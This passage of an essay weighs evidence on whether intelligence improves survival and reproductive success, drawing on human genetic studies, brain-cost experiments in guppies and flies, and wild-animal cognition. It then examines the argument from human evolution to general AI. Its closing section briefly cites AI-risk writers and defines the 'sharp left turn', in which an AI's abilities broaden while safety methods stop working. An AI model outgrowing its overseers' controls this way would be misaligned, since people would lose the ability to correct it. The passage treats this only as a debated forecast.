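If we treat the slopes as direct measures of these quantities, 2E is 0.04 and A + 2E is 0.25. So A is 0.21, E is 0.02, and genes account for 0.21 of the total of 0.23, or 91%. Arden and colleagues' full model, which also allows for how much each trait varies, gave 95%.

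Two results give reason to doubt that figure. The model implies a correlation of 0.32 between intelligence and lifespan, nearly three times what Arden and colleagues observed. Its estimates of the heritability of intelligence also range from 0.20 in the Danish sample to 0.98 in the Swedish one, which suggests that the samples were too small or too different to give stable estimates.

The age at testing is a more serious problem. The Swedish twins took their tests at an average age of 66 and the Danish twins at 76. By then, approaching illness may have lowered some people's scores. Only the American men took the test when young. In that sample, the more intelligent twin was no more likely to live longer, even in fraternal pairs, although the analysis of slopes did point towards a genetic explanation.

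In *The influence of familial factors on the intelligence-mortality association*, Christensen, Osler and colleagues (2017) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that genes and shared upbringing explain only a small part of the link between intelligence and mortality. They followed 7,316 male twins, tested at an average age of 19.5, to an average age of 63.5, and found the link within pairs as well as between unrelated people. When twins' scores differed by at least half a standard deviation, the lower-scoring twin died first in 55% of pairs. Christensen and colleagues studied more people and tested them all young, so their study is better evidence about deaths before old age. Genes may matter more for the later deaths that Arden and colleagues studied, since people die of different causes at different ages.

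Even if the 95% figure is right, it does not establish system integrity. Suppose a gene variant helps someone reason well, and that person understands a health warning and gives up smoking. The extra years of life are partly a genetic effect, but they come through intelligence and behaviour. In a twin study, this effect counts as genetic, just as it would if the variant strengthened the brain and heart separately. Arden and colleagues say that the genes may work through health choices or income.

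If intelligence itself lengthens life, it should do so whether a person owes it to genes or to experience. Genes would then account for about the same share of the link between intelligence and lifespan as they do of the differences in intelligence, which was 52% in Arden and colleagues' combined sample. The 95% estimated from twins is much higher, which is evidence for pleiotropy. However, when identical twins in their seventies get different scores, the difference may be mostly luck on the day or recent mental decline, neither of which would have affected how they looked after themselves for the previous fifty years.

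### Separating intelligence from schooling

Geneticists have since identified many variants that are slightly more common in people with high test scores. *What genome-wide association studies reveal* (Deary, Harris and Hill, 2019) reports that these variants overlap with those associated with having long-lived parents, with a genetic correlation of 0.36. The overlap could arise because intelligence improves health, because health improves intelligence, or because a sound body improves both.

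A method called Mendelian randomisation tries to distinguish between these possibilities. Chance decides which of a parent's two copies of a gene a child inherits, so inheriting a variant is a little like being randomly assigned to one arm of a medical trial. Suppose a variant raises test scores by 0.02 standard deviations and lowers body mass index, a measure of weight for height, by 0.018 units. If the variant affects weight only through intelligence, raising intelligence by one standard deviation lowers the index by 0.018/0.02, or 0.9 units. Researchers average this ratio over many variants.

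*Multivariable two-sample Mendelian randomization estimates of the effects of intelligence and education* (Davies, Hill and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to 138,670 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study. An increase of one standard deviation in intelligence lowered body mass index by 0.91 units, the proportion of current smokers by 3.5 percentage points and the proportion who had had a heart attack by 1.2 points. It lowered the proportion who died by only 0.1 points, with a confidence interval from 0.6 points lower to 0.3 points higher. The study was too short to settle whether intelligence affects survival, because only 2% of the group had died. A 24% lower death rate would have produced a difference of about 0.5 points, which is within that interval.

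All these estimates depend on the assumption that the variants affect health only through intelligence. If a variant also affects the heart directly, the method wrongly attributes that effect to intelligence. Education poses a similar problem, because most variants linked to intelligence are also linked to education. When Davies and colleagues estimated the two effects together, higher intelligence still raised income independently of education, but it was also associated with more drinking and less exercise. More education reduced smoking and body weight independently of intelligence.

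*Genetically determined intelligence and coronary artery disease risk* also estimates the effects of intelligence and education together. It finds that a one-standard-deviation increase in intelligence reduced the odds of coronary disease by 25%, while the same increase in education reduced them by 38%. *Educational attainment and diabetes risk*, published in 2026, reports that education has a stronger genetic correlation with body mass index (−0.27) than intelligence does (−0.14). Much of the health benefit of intelligence in modern countries therefore seems to come through schooling, or through traits such as persistence that keep people in school.

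Parents who carry genetic variants linked to education pass on some of them and also tend to provide a home with more books and less smoke, which makes the two influences hard to separate. Comparing siblings removes this problem, because chance alone decides which sibling gets which of the parents' variants. *Educational attainment, health outcomes and mortality* (Howe, Rasheed and colleagues, 2023) used data on nearly 73,000 siblings from Britain and Norway. An extra standard deviation of education cut the death rate by an estimated 24%, both in the ordinary analysis and in the sibling comparison. The confidence interval for the sibling estimate ran from halving the death rate to slightly raising it. Education's effects on smoking, weight and blood pressure were clearer and remained in the sibling comparison.

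*Heterogeneous associations of polygenic indices of 35 traits with mortality* (Lahtinen, Kaprio and colleagues, 2026) used polygenic indices, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants, to study 40,097 Finns, of whom 5,948 died. Each standard deviation increase in the index for education was associated with a 9% lower death rate. Results were generally similar in a separate group of 10,174 siblings, so family background probably does not explain most of the associations. The education index predicted deaths from accidents, violence, suicide and alcohol somewhat better than deaths from disease, and it barely predicted deaths among people who had reached 80. This pattern fits differences in behaviour better than a body that is healthier in every respect, though the index is for education and relates only indirectly to intelligence.

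A Norwegian study also casts doubt on system integrity. *Cognitive ability in offspring conscripts and cardiovascular disease risk* (Vinueza-Veloz, Jones and colleagues, 2024) compared conscripts' test scores with deaths from heart disease and stroke among their relatives. Aunts and uncles share about a quarter of a conscript's genes, while their partners usually share none through recent ancestry. If shared genes explained the link, a conscript's score should predict deaths among aunts and uncles better than among their partners. The hazard ratio was 0.91 in both groups. After adjusting for smoking, weight, cholesterol and blood pressure, it was close to 1 in both.

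This suggests that way of life matters a great deal. The comparison isn't perfect, since people often marry partners with similar education, who may therefore have similar gene variants. But it would be surprising if partners resembled the conscripts genetically as much as blood relatives do.

Together, the genetic studies make it likely that intelligence and closely related traits improve health partly through people's behavior, but they do not rule out a contribution from system integrity. They also do not show whether intelligence protected people who lived without schools or cigarettes.

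### Health without hospitals

Foragers die of different causes from those in the Scottish figures. In a 2007 comparison of small-scale societies, the anthropologists Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan attributed about 70% of deaths to illness, mostly infections, and about 20% to accidents and violence. Fewer than 10% came from the degenerative diseases, such as heart disease, that dominate the Scottish figures. The Scottish result on injuries is more relevant to foragers, but it mainly concerns injuries on roads and in factories and homes.

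Thomas McDade and colleagues did a more relevant study in 2007 among the Tsimane, the Bolivian farmers and foragers described earlier. They tested parents' knowledge of local plants and their uses. They also measured the height and body fat of 330 children aged 2 to 10, along with a substance in the blood that rises during infection. For each standard deviation increase in a mother's plant knowledge, her child was more than 1.5 times as likely to be in good health. Schooling and involvement in the market economy did not explain the difference.

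Plant knowledge could help because mothers use plants as both food and medicine. The result suggests that a mother's knowledge matters even where she has little access to doctors. It does not show that intelligent mothers know more, because knowledge also depends on interest and on having a good teacher. McDade and colleagues also did not measure survival. A healthy, well-connected mother might have both more time to learn about plants and healthier children.

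In a 1997 study in Nicaragua, Peter Sandiford and colleagues gave 1,294 mothers an intelligence test based on completing patterns, which requires no reading, and recorded whether their 7,475 children had survived. Children of mothers with higher scores were less likely to die before age five, even after the researchers controlled for a wide range of social and economic conditions. Learning to read made a large difference to child survival among mothers with low scores but very little among those with high scores. Apparently, intelligent mothers could find other ways to get the information that reading provided.

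This study comes closest to directly testing whether parental intelligence keeps children alive under difficult conditions. But Nicaraguan mothers could sometimes use clinics and packaged medicines, and intelligence may have made the difference by helping them decide when to do so. Children also inherit their mothers' genes, so system integrity could produce the same result without any better care. Testing fathers too would help to separate these explanations. A father passes on as many of these genes as a mother but usually provides less of the daily care, so if care matters more, a mother's score should predict survival better than a father's.

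Intelligence might also protect health through help from other people. In 2004, Lawrence Sugiyama described illness and injury among the Shiwiar, who hunt, gather and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon. Snakebites, infections, falls and other misfortunes often left adults unable to find food, sometimes for weeks. He argued that many people survived these periods only because others fed and looked after them, and that this help was important in the evolution of long human lives.

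If so, skill at winning and keeping allies also helped people survive, which would favour the broad view. But a good hunter might win allies simply by sharing meat, and Sugiyama did not test whether more intelligent people received more help. The Shiwiar evidence shows that there were chances for social intelligence to save lives, but not how often it did.

### What extra years add to fitness

The Scots who died during the follow-up died at an average age of 66, long after most people have finished having children. A trait that delays death from 75 to 78 therefore adds to fitness only if old people help their relatives.

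Foragers often reach old age. According to Gurven and Kaplan's life tables for hunter-gatherers, about 57% of newborns survive to 15, and 64% of those who reach 15 survive to 45. A person of 45 can expect to live about another 21 years. Foragers' average lifespan is low mainly because many die in childhood.

With these figures, we can compare the value of better survival at different ages. If an ability reduces the death rate by 10% during one stage of life, the proportion of people who survive that stage rises from *s* to *s*^0.9. For the last stage, the table uses the earlier formula for extra years.

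| Stage of life | Normal outcome | With a 10% lower death rate | How this adds to fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth to 15 | 57% survive | 60% survive | More people reach the age of having children |
| 15 to 45 | 64% survive | 67% survive | People have more children and can look after them for longer |
| After 45 | About 21 more years | About 22 more years | Older people can help children and grandchildren for longer |

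The survival gain in childhood increases the number of future parents by about 6%. The gain between 15 and 45 is almost as large in percentage terms, but some of the people it saves would otherwise have died after having several children. After 45, most of the benefit depends on how much one more year of an older person's help is worth.

That year could matter a good deal, as the grandmother hypothesis implies. In 2004, Mirkka Lahdenperä and colleagues tested one of its predictions using records of Finnish and Canadian women from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Women gained about two extra grandchildren for every ten years they lived beyond 50. A grandchild carries a quarter of a woman's genes and a child half, so two extra grandchildren are genetically equivalent to one extra child.

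However, families differ in health and wealth, and both could give a woman a longer life and more grandchildren. The women were also farmers, and their grandchildren may have needed different kinds of help than foragers' grandchildren. The result makes it likely that a grandmother's later years could add to her fitness, but a decade of later life might add more or less to a forager's fitness than to a Finnish farmer's.

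Older men and women can also contribute food and knowledge, so the theory that large brains and long lives evolved together includes later adulthood in the period when earlier learning is useful. The value of those years probably falls with age. A person of 50 can carry a child, dig tubers and remember how people got through the last drought, but by 80 the same person may still have the memory and need others to provide food.

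A modest effect of intelligence would therefore have added most to fitness by improving the survival of young children, which makes the Nicaraguan study more relevant to human evolution than its size suggests. The Scottish and Israeli studies measure people's own survival after age 11 or 16, so they leave out most of the deaths that would have mattered most among foragers.

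## Whether intelligence raises reproductive success once its costs are counted

As in the earlier example with invented figures, intelligence could have helped people survive and raise children and still not have spread, if the brain it required reduced fitness by more than this help raised it. Biologists have measured some of the real disadvantages in animals, and geneticists have tried to estimate the net effect in people.

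### How animals pay for a brain

Most research on the disadvantages of intelligence concerns the energy the brain uses. *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates* (Heldstab, Isler and colleagues, 2022) reports that the brain of a resting adult human uses 20–25% of the body's energy but makes up only 2% of its weight. If energy use rises in proportion to size, a brain 10% larger would raise the body's total energy use by 2% to 2.5%. Young animals' brains use an even larger share, sometimes over half, and in human children this slows the growth of the rest of the body. The brain also needs a constant supply of energy, and when an animal is starving, its fat can meet only about 60–70% of that need.

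A species with a larger brain must reliably take in more energy or spend less on something else. Diet and season affect the supply. Mammals that eat fruit, insects or meat tend to have larger brains than those that eat grass or leaves, and a comparison of 1,104 mammal species found that hibernators have smaller brains than related species that stay active. Savings are harder to identify. Heldstab and colleagues found little or no evidence in birds, primates or mammals in general for the well-known theory that large brains evolved at the expense of the gut. The clearest saving is in reproduction, as larger-brained mammals and birds grow up more slowly, start breeding later and breed less often.

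Humans have partly avoided that loss. They use up to 800 kilocalories a day more than the other great apes, and mothers get help from fathers and other relatives, so women can have large-brained babies at fairly short intervals. Among mammals, larger brains evolved along with care from fathers but not from other helpers, perhaps because fathers help more consistently.

Heldstab and colleagues conclude that an ability which doesn't improve an animal's energy supply has to raise survival or reproduction a great deal before selection favours it. This gives some support to the foraging theory, since skill at finding food helps feed the brain directly, while skill at outwitting a rival does so only if the winner eats better. But the energy argument also favours social abilities that bring in food. A mother who can keep a reliable partner or win her relatives' help, for example, gets more food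 for her children.

### Guppies with larger brains

Comparisons between species can't show whether a larger brain itself causes the losses that go with it. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, therefore changed brain size by selective breeding. They started with three groups of 75 pairs of guppies, let each pair breed, and then killed the parents to weigh their brains. In each group, they founded one line from the offspring of the 15 pairs with the largest brains for their body size, and another from the offspring of the 15 pairs with the smallest. After two generations, brain size differed by 9% between the large-brained and small-brained lines, and later by about 14%. Body size did not differ.

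The larger brains seem to have helped with learning. *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) defends this conclusion for females against two critics, Susan Healy and Candy Rowe. *A larger brain confers a benefit* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) found that large-brained males learned the way through a maze to a female faster. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* found no such advantage when females had to learn which of two colours was correct. The correct colour switched ten times, and a larger brain did not help them adopt a better strategy.

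Other experiments on these lines measured parts of fitness.

| Measure | Large-brained guppies | Small-brained guppies |
|---|---|---|
| Females alive after 13 weeks with a predator | 50% | 44% |
| Males alive after 13 weeks with a predator | 38% | 40% |
| Average lifespan alone, with plenty of food | 1,044 days | 1,274 days |
| Number of offspring | Fewer | More |
| Growth when young | Slower | Faster |
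| Gut | Smaller | Larger |
| First-line (innate) immune response | Weaker | Stronger |

In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015) put 800 guppies into each of six artificial streams and added a pike cichlid, a fish that hunts them in the wild. Large-brained females escaped more often than small-brained ones, probably because they judged the danger better. Large-brained males had no such advantage. They were also more colourful, which attracts predators as well as mates and may have cancelled any benefit of their brains.

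Large-brained females were 15% more likely to survive than small-brained ones, but having 13% fewer offspring would cancel that advantage. *Being Smart Comes at a Price*, a summary of the original experiment, reports that large-brained fish did have fewer young, though the young were of normal size. The predator experiment also understated the burden of a large brain in a poor season, because the researchers fed the fish nearly as much as they could eat.

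In the lifespan experiment, reported in *Large brains, short life*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019) kept each fish alone in a tank, with no predators or rivals. Small-brained fish lived 22% longer than large-brained fish. The researchers suggest that large-brained fish have less energy left for maintaining the rest of their bodies. In the streams, however, more than half of the guppies died by the age of about a year, so few would have lived long enough for faster ageing to matter. A larger brain can therefore lengthen life where predators are the main danger but shorten it where there are none.

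These experiments are good evidence that a larger brain has both benefits and drawbacks. The drawbacks are probably greater in the experiments than they would be if brain size evolved slowly, because a few generations of breeding for brain size give the rest of the body little time to adapt. In human ancestors, diet, child care and the pace of growth had about two million years to change along with the brain.

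### Flies that learn well

Breeding animals for learning ability avoids the assumption that larger brains are cleverer. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki did this by offering fruit flies two fruit-flavoured foods, one made bitter with quinine. Later they offered both without quinine and bred from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. In 2003 they reported that larvae from the resulting lines competed less well for scarce food than larvae from unselected lines. In 2008, Joep Burger, Kawecki and others found that flies from lines bred for learning also had lifespans 15% shorter. Flies from other lines, bred for long life, learned almost 40% less well when young.

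Khan and colleagues, by contrast, found in 2025 that flies bred to learn well lived longer. They gave flies an electric shock along with one of two odours, then tested which odour the flies approached. They bred one line from flies that avoided the odour linked to the shock and another from flies that approached it. After 12 generations, the first line lived 44% longer on average than the original flies, while the second line's lifespan was 20–24% shorter.

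The results may conflict because the tests selected for different things. To be selected for breeding, flies in Khan and colleagues' experiment had to pass four tests, two of them a day after training. A fly with a good memory could still fail if it had a poor sense of smell or weak legs. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the flies' senses. The experiment may therefore have selected partly for general vigour, which would lengthen life.

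The starting populations also differed. Khan and colleagues crossed seven laboratory strains, some of which may have carried mutations that damaged both the brain and the rest of the body. Selection for learning would remove such mutations and so improve lifespan too. In a population that has already lost most of them, better learning is more likely to require energy that the fly would otherwise use to grow or repair itself. Selection for learning could therefore lengthen life in one population and shorten it in another, even if both experiments measured learning accurately.

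The earlier experiments are stronger evidence because they compared several selected populations with several unselected ones. Khan and colleagues describe only one line bred in each direction, and chance or inbreeding can change the lifespan of a single line. They also counted successive generations as separate data points, although each generation descended from the one before. They suggest that genes for keeping DNA intact support both memory and long life, which fits the idea of system integrity, but they acknowledge that they have not shown what causes what.

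### Cleverness in the wild

A wild animal's breeding success reflects both the benefits and the costs of its intelligence. In a 2018 study, Benjamin Ashton and colleagues gave 56 wild Australian magpies four tests, which included learning a colour and remembering where food was. Birds that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and females with higher overall scores had more young. Birds in larger groups also did better on the tests. Living in a large group might have helped females both learn and breed, so the study does not prove that cleverness raised their breeding success.

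*Spatial cognitive ability is associated with longevity in food-caching chickadees* (Welklin, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 227 mountain chickadees, small birds that hide tens of thousands of pieces of food each autumn and depend on finding them in winter. Each bird wore an electronic tag that opened only one of eight feeders, and the researchers counted how many wrong feeders it visited before the right one. According to their model, birds with the best spatial memory live 3.1 years on average, and those with the worst live 1.2 years. The birds breed once a year and lay about seven eggs, so the difference could mean about 14 more eggs over a lifetime, though not all of these would produce surviving young.

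When the researchers changed each bird's feeder, the birds that learned the new one fastest did not live longer than the others. Performance on this test was also unrelated to performance on the first. In chickadees, therefore, long life goes with a specialised ability used to find stored food, not with general flexibility.

Other studies have reached different conclusions about how general the useful abilities are. In *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023) tested 143 mice and found that problem-solving and self-control predicted survival, but a combined measure of general intelligence did not. In *Cognitive performance is linked to fitness in a wild primate*, Fichtel, Henke-von der Malsburg and Kappeler (2023) found that wild mouse lemurs with better test scores lived longer. Lemurs that explored more also lived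 longer, even though they tended to score worse, so cognitive ability was evidently only one of several ways to survive.

*How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?* (Madden, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 such studies, covering 26 species and 211 relationships between test performance and some measure of fitness. The relationship was not significant in 149 cases, positive in 48 and negative in 14. If ability never affected fitness, about 11 of the 211 tests should have been significant by chance, roughly half in each direction. Chance cannot easily explain 48 positive results, but researchers may have left many null results unpublished. Larger studies were less likely to find a relationship, which is a common sign of that problem. Madden and colleagues decided against a formal meta-analysis because they doubted it would give reliable conclusions.

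In their statistical model, the chance of finding a significant relationship is 43% when researchers measure survival and 9% when they measure reproduction. None of the studies measured an animal's total contribution to later generations, and many long-lived animals had their young counted for only one season, so this difference doesn't mean that cleverness matters less for reproduction. Significant relationships were also more common for broad abilities, such as problem-solving, than for specific ones. This is some support for the view that benefits add up across tasks, although a problem-solving test may just be more likely to include the one ability that matters. Only 17 of the 211 relationships involved a general measure combining several tests.

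One reason benefits may be hard to detect in social species, according to *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition*, is that many animals can gain from the decisions of a few skilled ones. A forager who works out where the game has gone may feed the whole camp, so his intelligence would help everyone survive without giving him many more children than his neighbours. Even a real advantage leads to evolution only if children inherit the ability. In *The heritability of spatial memory and caching behaviour in a food-storing bird*, Vámos, McCallum and Shaw (2025) describe the evidence on heritability from wild animals as mixed, although spatial memory is heritable in the chickadees.

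### Intelligence and family size today

In modern countries, researchers can directly count how many children people have had by the end of their reproductive years. Augustine Kong and colleagues did this in 2017 for 109,120 Icelanders, using a polygenic index for education. People with higher indices had fewer children and had them later, and the pattern was stronger in women. It remained after the researchers adjusted for how much schooling people had received. Among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average index fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade.

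In 2016, Jonathan Beauchamp found selection in the same direction among Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953. He estimated that it lowered genetic potential for education by about one and a half months of schooling per generation. Actual schooling rose by far more over the same period because of social change.

However, Martin Kolk and Kieron Barclay reported in 2019 that Swedish men born between 1951 and 1967 had more children if they had scored higher on the military's intelligence test. The main difference was in whether a man became a father at all. The pattern became stronger when Kolk and Barclay compared brothers, so shared family background does not explain it. Compared with a brother who had an IQ of about 100, a man in the lowest-scoring group had 0.56 fewer children, and a man in the highest-scoring group had 0.09 more.

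The findings differ partly because the studies measured different things. The Swedish study measured ability, and only in men, while the other two used genes linked to schooling, which also depends on persistence and other traits. Social conditions also matter. Long education takes up years in which people, especially women, could have children, and contraception lets them wait. But a man with a steady job may find a partner more easily. Whether intelligent people have more children depends on which of these effects is larger, and that can change with the job market or the price of child care.

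Modern fertility is a poor guide to ancestral selection. In rich countries nearly all children survive, so being better at keeping them alive no longer adds much to parents' fitness, although it was probably one of the largest benefits among foragers. Without reliable contraception, people who had more food could also have more surviving children. Eric Alden Smith's 2004 review found that better hunters had higher reproductive success in all five societies he examined, including the Ache, the Hadza and the !Kung. In 2016, Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi found that higher-status men also had higher reproductive success across 33 non-industrial societies, with an average correlation of about 0.19. Neither result shows that intelligence was the cause, because strength, family connections and good health can also make a man a good hunter or a leader.

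### Selection in ancient DNA

Ancient DNA gives a longer record than family registers. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, together with 6,438 living people, in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*. They used genetic similarity to predict how common each variant should be in each person's population, then tested whether knowing when people lived improved the prediction. If a variant kept becoming more common across different times and places by more than ancestry could explain, selection was the likely reason.

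Akbari and colleagues applied a similar test to polygenic indices. Over 10,000 years, the average index for intelligence test scores rose by 0.74 standard deviations, the index for years of schooling by 0.63 and the index for household income by 1.12. Most of the change happened more than 2,000 years ago.

The breeder's equation gives a rough estimate of the strength of this selection. Ten thousand years is about 360 generations, so the intelligence index rose by about 0.002 standard deviations per generation. Because the index consists only of genes, its heritability is 1, and the selection differential is also 0.002. People with an index one standard deviation higher therefore had a fitness advantage of about 0.2%. If the index correlated at 0.25 with ability and affected fitness only through ability, the advantage per standard deviation of ability would be about 0.8%. A net advantage that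 small, with the costs already subtracted, would be almost impossible to detect in a field study of foragers.

Population mixture could produce a false result. Farmers from the Near East and later herders from the steppe moved into Europe, and their arrival could change an index without any selection. The index for height seemed to change dramatically before a correction for ancestry, but showed no significant change after it. The schooling result held in two further checks. It appeared again when Akbari and colleagues used variant effects from studies of East Asians, whose population history is separate, and more weakly when they used effects estimated within families. Mixture is therefore unlikely to explain all of the rise. Earlier research in this field still gives reason for caution, because 20 of the 38 genetic regions that previous studies had identified as under selection did not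 pass the new test.

It is harder to tell which trait selection favoured. Nobody took intelligence tests 8,000 years ago, and almost nobody went to school. A variant that now helps a child stay in school might once have affected patience, sleep or resistance to disease. Akbari and colleagues tried to separate variants linked to schooling through test performance from those linked to it in other ways. Both groups showed signs of selection and did not differ significantly. Variants linked to brain volume showed no sign of selection.

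Among the other indices, those for body fat, schizophrenia and smoking fell, while the one for walking pace rose. Variants that reduce traits related to type 2 diabetes overlap heavily with those that raise test scores, schooling and income. If farming made it harmful to store much fat, selection against storing fat could have raised the intelligence index as a by-product, as colour is in Sober's sorting toy. Selection for intelligence could equally have lowered the index for body fat. We can't tell from the data which change, if either, caused the other.

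The human brain reached roughly its present size long before this period, so even direct selection for intelligence among early farmers would not explain why it first evolved. The results also track change over time in one region, so they are not evidence of how living populations compare.

The Icelandic figures also suggest that selection can change direction quickly. The schooling index there fell about 16 times as fast as it had risen in the ancient samples. A decline at that pace would undo the previous ten thousand years' rise in about six centuries, though the comparison is rough because the two indices came from different data.

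## The argument from human evolution to artificial intelligence

In its simplest form, the argument from human evolution to AI is:

1. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for success at a small set of tasks, such as finding food, making simple tools and dealing with one another.
2. Their descendants can do science and engineering, which were not among those tasks.
3. So selection for success at narrow tasks can produce general ability.
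4. So training an AI on narrow tasks might produce general ability too.

The last step also assumes that AI training shares whatever feature of natural selection made humans broadly capable. The best-known published versions of the argument are stated more carefully than this outline.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, give one version of the argument in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that people now fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than sperm whales in machines they designed, although our ancestors rarely faced an engineering task harder than building a spear. They conclude that selection somehow made our ancestors good at solving problems in general. They use the example to show that general intelligence is real,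 and do not claim that any narrow training would produce it.

Yudkowsky makes a fuller version of this argument in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of a debate about how fast AI will advance. He argues that selection favoured brains that were good at chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other people, and that the same brains turned out to be general enough to build nuclear power plants. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time. If humans gained so many abilities so soon after their lineage split from that of chimpanzees, some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must be able to produce them all at once.

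Ngo (2020) makes a more practical argument in *AGI safety from first principles*. Evolution and childhood prepared people for tasks different from most modern jobs, but the skills they gave us, especially abstraction, were general enough to carry over. Developers can't easily train an AI directly to run a company, because there are too few chief executives to learn from and every decision depends on too much context. They could instead train it on tasks with plenty of data, such as following instructions in a simulated world, and rely on skills like planning to transfer. Ngo's argument is easier to defend because the training tasks can be numerous, though they must be unlike the final ones.

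### Whether ancestral selection was narrow

In *The space of minds* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that animals evolved under much broader pressure than language models face. An animal has to handle many tasks at once, including competing with rivals, and failing at any of them can kill it. A language model first learns to imitate human text. Developers then reward it for solving set problems, and companies favour versions that users like. A model that fails at one task, such as counting the letters in "strawberry", only loses a little reward.

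Natural selection penalises gaps in ability more heavily than most AI training does. Suppose an animal must survive ten dangers in turn and has a 90% chance with each. It survives them all about 35% of the time. A second animal always survives nine of the dangers but never survives the tenth. Its average success rate is also 90%, but it always dies. Training that rewards the average would score the two animals equally, while natural selection would eliminate the second.

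Karpathy overstates how unforgiving nature is, because foragers often come home with nothing and eat food that others share. But the knowledge that hunters need shows that the ancestral environment was varied, so the claim that selection depended on only a few simple tasks is weak.

Defenders can reply that ancestral tasks, however varied, did not include metallurgy or nuclear physics, so people must still have transferred old skills to new problems. They can also point out that chimpanzees, ravens and squirrels face many tasks and clever rivals too, yet none can do algebra. Broad selection is therefore evidently not sufficient for general ability, though it may be necessary. Karpathy's objection counts most against expecting broad ability from an AI trained on one game. It hardly affects Ngo's version, which allows the training to be as varied as developers like.

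### Selection for something else

Some people had argued that AI abilities would rise abruptly because human abilities did so after the split from chimpanzees. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano responded in a 2018 blog post, which Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) quotes at length. He argued that selection was not mainly favouring chimpanzees for technology, science or the accumulation of culture, so simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could have gone unused for a long time. In his account, these abilities improved quickly once circumstances changed and selection began to favour them.

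AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems at every stage. They will probably adopt simple improvements as they find them, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. Christiano added that human intelligence helps groups far more than it helps the individuals on whom selection acts, because a person gains little from passing on knowledge.

In this reply, Christiano accepts that broad ability can appear as a by-product. His argument depends on that possibility, because he claims that a process can improve one measure steadily while others change abruptly. But he disputes how much we can learn from human evolution about systems that people select for usefulness throughout development. If developers aim for breadth directly, they don't need to hope that narrow training will produce it.

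In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky agrees that breadth might develop along a different path if developers aim for it. But he thinks chimpanzees are bad at technology because they are not general, and that this matters more than what selection happened to favour. A nuclear plant requires physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else, and no natural environment could have trained a species in each of them separately. So there must be ways of thinking that work across all these subjects, and AI developers might come across one.

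Ngo doubts that developers will avoid evolution's oversights. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about their limits. Someone who had seen only chimpanzees would probably not have predicted how much culture could add to their fitness. Developers may also be unable to specify the abilities they want. They might train AI on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that the skills generalise, as happened with the language model GPT-3. Broad ability would then be a by-product of training for something else, as it was in evolution. Ngo gave a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple, powerful improvement to AI. He called these estimates very uncertain, but they show that he found Christiano's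 argument plausible but not convincing.

### Brains or culture

Yudkowsky infers from a small genetic change that humans gained a powerful general way of thinking. The change may instead have let people build on one another's knowledge, and their broad ability may have come later, from what they learned.

Pope (2023) defends this explanation in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, and another version of the essay, *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, gives the same reasoning. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many subjects while the methods for keeping it safe stop working. Most animals learn a great deal in their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, whereas humans pass some of it on.

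Pope illustrates the difference with rough numbers. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if people pass on only a ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture advances around 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. The figure is unreliable, because nobody knows how to count a brain's adjustments and one generation of selection can change many genes. But lifetime learning is so much faster than genetic change that the conclusion would hold even if the numbers were far off.

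On this account, people became able to do so many things because each generation inherited knowledge of more subjects. The comparable change for an AI would be broader training data. Pope therefore thinks human history gives no reason to expect an AI's abilities to broaden suddenly without such data.

Small improvements in learning can have large effects on culture, as Ngo also points out in an essay on the debate. If each person copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill passes through an average of 1/(1 − *p*) people before someone gets it wrong. That is 10 people if *p* is 90%, 20 if it is 95% and 100 if it is 99%. So a species could go from almost no lasting culture to a great deal of it without any sudden change in how well individuals reason.

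However, culture could only build on people's existing capacity to learn. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest judging generality by how much something can learn rather than how much it knows. A mouse can learn a maze, but no amount of exposure to human knowledge would teach it physics.

Whether the human precedent applies to AI depends on whether training is more like evolution or childhood. If training is like evolution, a trained model is like a newborn child, who may later learn subjects that played no part in selection. If it is like childhood, the training data is the model's education, and a narrow education would leave large gaps. Today's language models fit the childhood comparison better in one respect, because they acquire most of their knowledge in training and then, as Karpathy notes, start each use from fixed weights, the numbers that store what they have learned. But they can also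 pick up new tasks from instructions and examples, so neither comparison fits perfectly.

### How general people are

The argument from human evolution depends on human intelligence being general. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that evolution specialised people for survival in the physical world, and that people seem general to themselves only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Chess feels harder than walking to people but proved much easier for computers, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess player ever, but programs that are not especially hard to write can beat him. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards.

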